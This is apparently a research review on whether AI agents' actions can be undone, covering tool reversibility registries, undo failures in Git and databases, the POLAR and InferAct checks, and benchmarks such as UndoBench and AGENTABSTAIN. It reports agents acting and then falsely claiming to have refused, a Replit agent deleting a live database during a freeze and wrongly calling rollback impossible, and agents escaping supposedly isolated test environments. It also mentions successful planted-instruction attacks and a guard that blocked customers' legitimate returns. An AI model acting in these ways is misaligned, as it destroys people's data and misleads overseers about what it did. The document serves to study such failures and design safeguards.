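Developers can already mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes and compared them with their own registry. The classifications differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had marks that translated to "no effect". If an agent had to ask permission for anything at R2 or above, using the marks instead of the registry would let it use 20 tools without asking that would require permission under the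 registry. It would also make the agent ask about 41 tools that would not. One cause is that the marks cannot indicate that an action is compensable.

The registry could also be wrong, since its authors drafted it with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, drawn from every class, and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools. An AI system had proposed most of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, so Waghmare and Sufi call the result neither independent agreement nor an estimate of accuracy. The pattern of disagreement is still informative:

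| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class | Harder to undo | Easier to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The two sets of ratings agreed on 58 of the 68 tools in the top and bottom classes, but on only 17 of the 80 in between. Agreement is somewhat easier at the ends, where a rating can move in only one direction. But of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, Sufi kept that rating for only one. The disagreements included whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would be able to carry out the recovery. Reviewers have to settle such questions to decide whether an undo plan would work, and the questions were hard here even for single, documented actions.

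Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their classes would have made the agent stop and ask. In 29 runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable. Their guard would have made the agent ask before all 29 actions. A simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

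Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule 1,895. A reversibility check is supposed to let agents proceed with work that people can easily undo. The guard saved no interruptions in these runs, presumably because hardly any changes counted as exactly restorable.

### Undo commands that restore too little or too much

Waghmare and Sufi then tried some of the undo commands. Git, a program that records versions of a project, calls each saved version a commit. Its documented way to undo a commit, a soft reset, usually restored everything they measured. But it failed when the agent had made the commit partway through a merge, which combines two lines of work. The reset restored the files and the earlier position in the project's history, but not the markers showing that a merge was under way, so someone who checked only the files would have thought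 the undo had worked.

Other commands undid too much. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the colleague's work, and the same thing happened in all four versions of the test. Another method instead compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

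The same problem appeared in Git and in a database. When a colleague had made a Git commit after the agent's, rolling back one commit removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's. In the database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted.

This last undo satisfies the definition of reversibility from automated planning, because the actions lead back to the earlier state. It would also pass any test that compared only the first state with the last. A reviewer therefore has to forecast what other people will have done by the time anyone uses the undo plan, even for something as small as a database table.

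Whether people can undo an action also depends on details that aren't in its name. For example, reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost a draft in a richer editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results show how an undo can fail but not how often it does.

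### Searching for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* describes a check that looks for an undo plan before the agent acts. A human curator first records which tools reverse the effects of which others, and how well. When the agent proposes some actions, POLAR works backwards from the last one and looks for an inverse of each. Every inverse step gets a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores the curator's confidence in the entry.
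- An inverse that works only under some condition scores the same if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensating action scores the curator's confidence multiplied by (1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee.
- An action scores 0 if it uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system.

The score of a sequence is the score of its weakest step. POLAR blocks the agent if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. If the curator's confidence in a compensating action is 0.9, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which passes, but a loss of 0.2 gives 0.72, and POLAR blocks the agent. The curator sets these numbers, so they include a judgement about which losses matter.

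Scoring a sequence by its weakest step lets one irreversible action block it, as a strict reversibility check requires. But the score doesn't reflect how small losses accumulate. Ten steps that each score 0.81 pass as easily as one, even if the total of ten cancellation fees would be unacceptable.

The tested version of POLAR doesn't fully predict the state an action will leave behind, and it checks its conditions against the state before the action. Opponents of reversibility checks would expect this weakness. *POLAR* therefore calls the inverse sequence a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed".

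The researchers tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business, and scored how well the agent completed its tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. With POLAR, the mean score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12.

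Results were worse on the shop tasks, where the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had repeatedly stopped it from processing returns and exchanges because these had effects outside the system, even though customers may have been entitled to them.

Even the gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In a test with one of the weaker models, the researchers allowed POLAR to use only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version of POLAR.

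*POLAR* also notes that task scores don't measure prevented harm. The researchers counted 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody labelled which would have done damage. Nobody ran the inverse sequences to see whether they worked either, so the experiment can't show how many false passes the check allowed.

### A check of intentions on the same tasks

*POLAR* proposes that designers ask "does an admissible inverse exist?" instead of asking whether a language model can judge an action to be safe. It argues that people can inspect the answer to the question about inverses step by step. This argument is close to the case for preferring a reversibility check to a desirability check.

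The experiment happens to include a rough comparison. The researchers also tried an adaptation of InferAct, a method by Haishuo Fang and colleagues in which a language model judges whether the agent's action fits what the user wants. The two checks divided the 18 combinations as follows:

| Tasks | Higher score with POLAR | Higher score with InferAct |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 models | 0 models |
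| Shop | 1 model | 5 models |
| Telephone company | 1 model | 5 models |

Neither check was consistently better, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison was also uneven, because InferAct called a language model twice for each proposed change and took the preceding steps into account, while POLAR called none. Fitting a user's wishes is also narrower than being good all things considered, since a user can ask for something harmful. The scores measure how many tasks the agents completed properly, not how often each check was right.

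### Building the undo into the work

Other systems prepare an undo in advance and use it only if something goes wrong. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) borrows a database method called a saga, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if a flight booking fails after the hotel and train have been booked, the system cancels both.

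Chang and Geng report that plans stayed more consistent under this method than when language models worked alone, particularly after unexpected changes. In *POLAR*'s experiment, a simplified version raised the score in 7 of the 18 combinations, one fewer than POLAR. The method relies on every compensating action working when needed, but a hotel, for example, may keep the deposit after a booking is cancelled.

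STRATUS, a group of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems, goes further by treating each attempted repair as a trial. It records the starting state and each action the agents take, and tracks how severe the fault is. If the repair has made things worse, an undo agent reverses those actions, starting with the latest. Yinfang Chen and colleagues, who developed STRATUS, reported in 2025 that it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two collections of repair problems.

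With STRATUS, nobody has to know in advance whether a repair is a good idea, but the designers need a reliable undo for every action they allow and a rough measure of harm afterwards. This is some of the best practical support for the view that reversibility is easier to check when people act in stages. But the conditions are favourable, because monitoring usually detects a failing computer system quickly. In the lake, measured severity might stay flat for years while the weeds spread.

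There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud computing, reports that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and it found only one study of agent applications in real use. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) adds that a single agent may edit local files, a database and an outside web service during one task. Researchers have studied coordinated rollback within several kinds of system, but not across such a mix. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's changes must leave the others' work intact.

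A working undo is also useful when nothing has failed but people have changed their minds. *Revisable by Design*, which sorts actions into four classes much like Waghmare and Sufi's five, reports an experiment on this with simulated tools and 1,008 runs of the language model DeepSeek-V3. In each run, the user's wishes changed just after the agent had done something that conflicted with the new wishes. For example, the user might ask for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner.

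One method went back only as far as the first conflicting action, compensated for it and continued from there. A language model rated its results 3.07 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.17 for starting again and 1.99 for ignoring the new instructions. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting again discarded 11.41.

The method's rating fell from 3.70 when every tool was harmless or exactly reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter of them were. Part of this drop had another cause, because an agent that knew the final instructions from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36. The researchers had labelled every tool correctly by design, so the experiment measures how much reversibility helps when the reversible actions are already known. It doesn't test how hard they are to identify.

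### What agents report about their own actions

An agent that can carry out a plan can't necessarily clean up after it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks with and without a fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when there was no fault. In the faulty version, an action such as a payment went through, but the agent never received the confirmation. The agents recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could handle without the fault.

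The agents failed because they didn't know what state they had left behind. Some retried after the error, which duplicated the payment or other effect in 53.3% of trials. When the agent labelled its requests and the server could recognise a repeated one, every recovery succeeded. The main tests used two small, fairly old models, but two newer commercial models showed the same gap. A town could be similarly overconfident if it rehearsed its undo plan only when everything else was going well.

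*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. More capable models weren't reliably better at stopping, though the models tested predate the newest ones.

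The agents also showed little extra caution about changing things. They declined 63% of the time when a task involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of the time when it only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted one another. In 115 of the runs where the agent should have held back (2.6%), it acted and then claimed to have refused, so anyone who trusted the claim would not know there was anything to undo.

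Agents can also wrongly report that an action is irreversible. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin said that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up recoverable data.

Researchers usually make such mistakes harmless by testing agents in an isolated environment they can reset. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated.

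### An experiment to compare the two checks

None of these studies asked reviewers to judge both the reversibility and the desirability of the same plans and then checked how often each judgment was right. Researchers could do this with software agents, because they can run every plan on a copy of the system and watch what happens.

Suppose the plans concern a small company's website, records and customer accounts. The researchers would need good plans and bad ones, with reversible and irreversible examples of each, so that reviewers couldn't use one property to guess the other. The researchers could also borrow the paired design of Liu and colleagues. Each plan would have a twin that differed in one detail, such as whether the backup included last week's orders or whether a discount went to the right customers. A reviewer would get credit only for judging both twins correctly, so approving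 or rejecting everything would score zero, and random guessing would score at most 25%.

To find out which plans were really reversible, the researchers would run each one and let simulated customers and staff keep working for a while. An independent team would then try to restore everything on an agreed list, within a fixed budget and without destroying anyone's later work. Several teams might have to try, since one team's failure doesn't prove that the plan is irreversible.

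It would be harder to establish which plans were desirable. The company's owners, staff and customers could study the results at length and say whether they would have wanted the plan. The researchers should report any disagreement among them, because it is part of what makes desirability hard to check.

The researchers would assign each reviewer at random to one of the two questions, with the same time and the same AI assistant. Half of each group would also receive the planner's evidence, either an undo plan or an account of the expected benefits and harms. Comparing the halves would show how much of any advantage comes from that evidence. Waghmare and Sufi say that a proper test of their own classes would need blinded raters, enough evidence about each tool and a fixed rule about which effects count, and this experiment would need the same.

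The most important measure would be the false-pass rate. The researchers should compare the checks at the same rate of wrongly rejected plans, since reviewers can avoid false passes by rejecting nearly everything, as POLAR did with the airline. For each check, an experiment would need about 430 independent judgements of plans that ought to fail it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 10% and 5%.

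The researchers should then repeat the test with a planner that tries thousands of variations and submits the highest-scoring plan it predicts will pass. They should also run a version in which reviewers approve one stage at a time and see its results before approving the next. A check might do well on ordinary plans but lose its advantage against this planner, or it might have an advantage only when people carry out the plan in stages.

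The experiment couldn't use plans that are beyond everyone's understanding, because somebody has to establish the right answers. The researchers could partly get around this by using reviewers who know much less than the planner and the independent team, then widening that gap in knowledge to see which check gets worse faster. They would still learn little about effects that take decades to appear.
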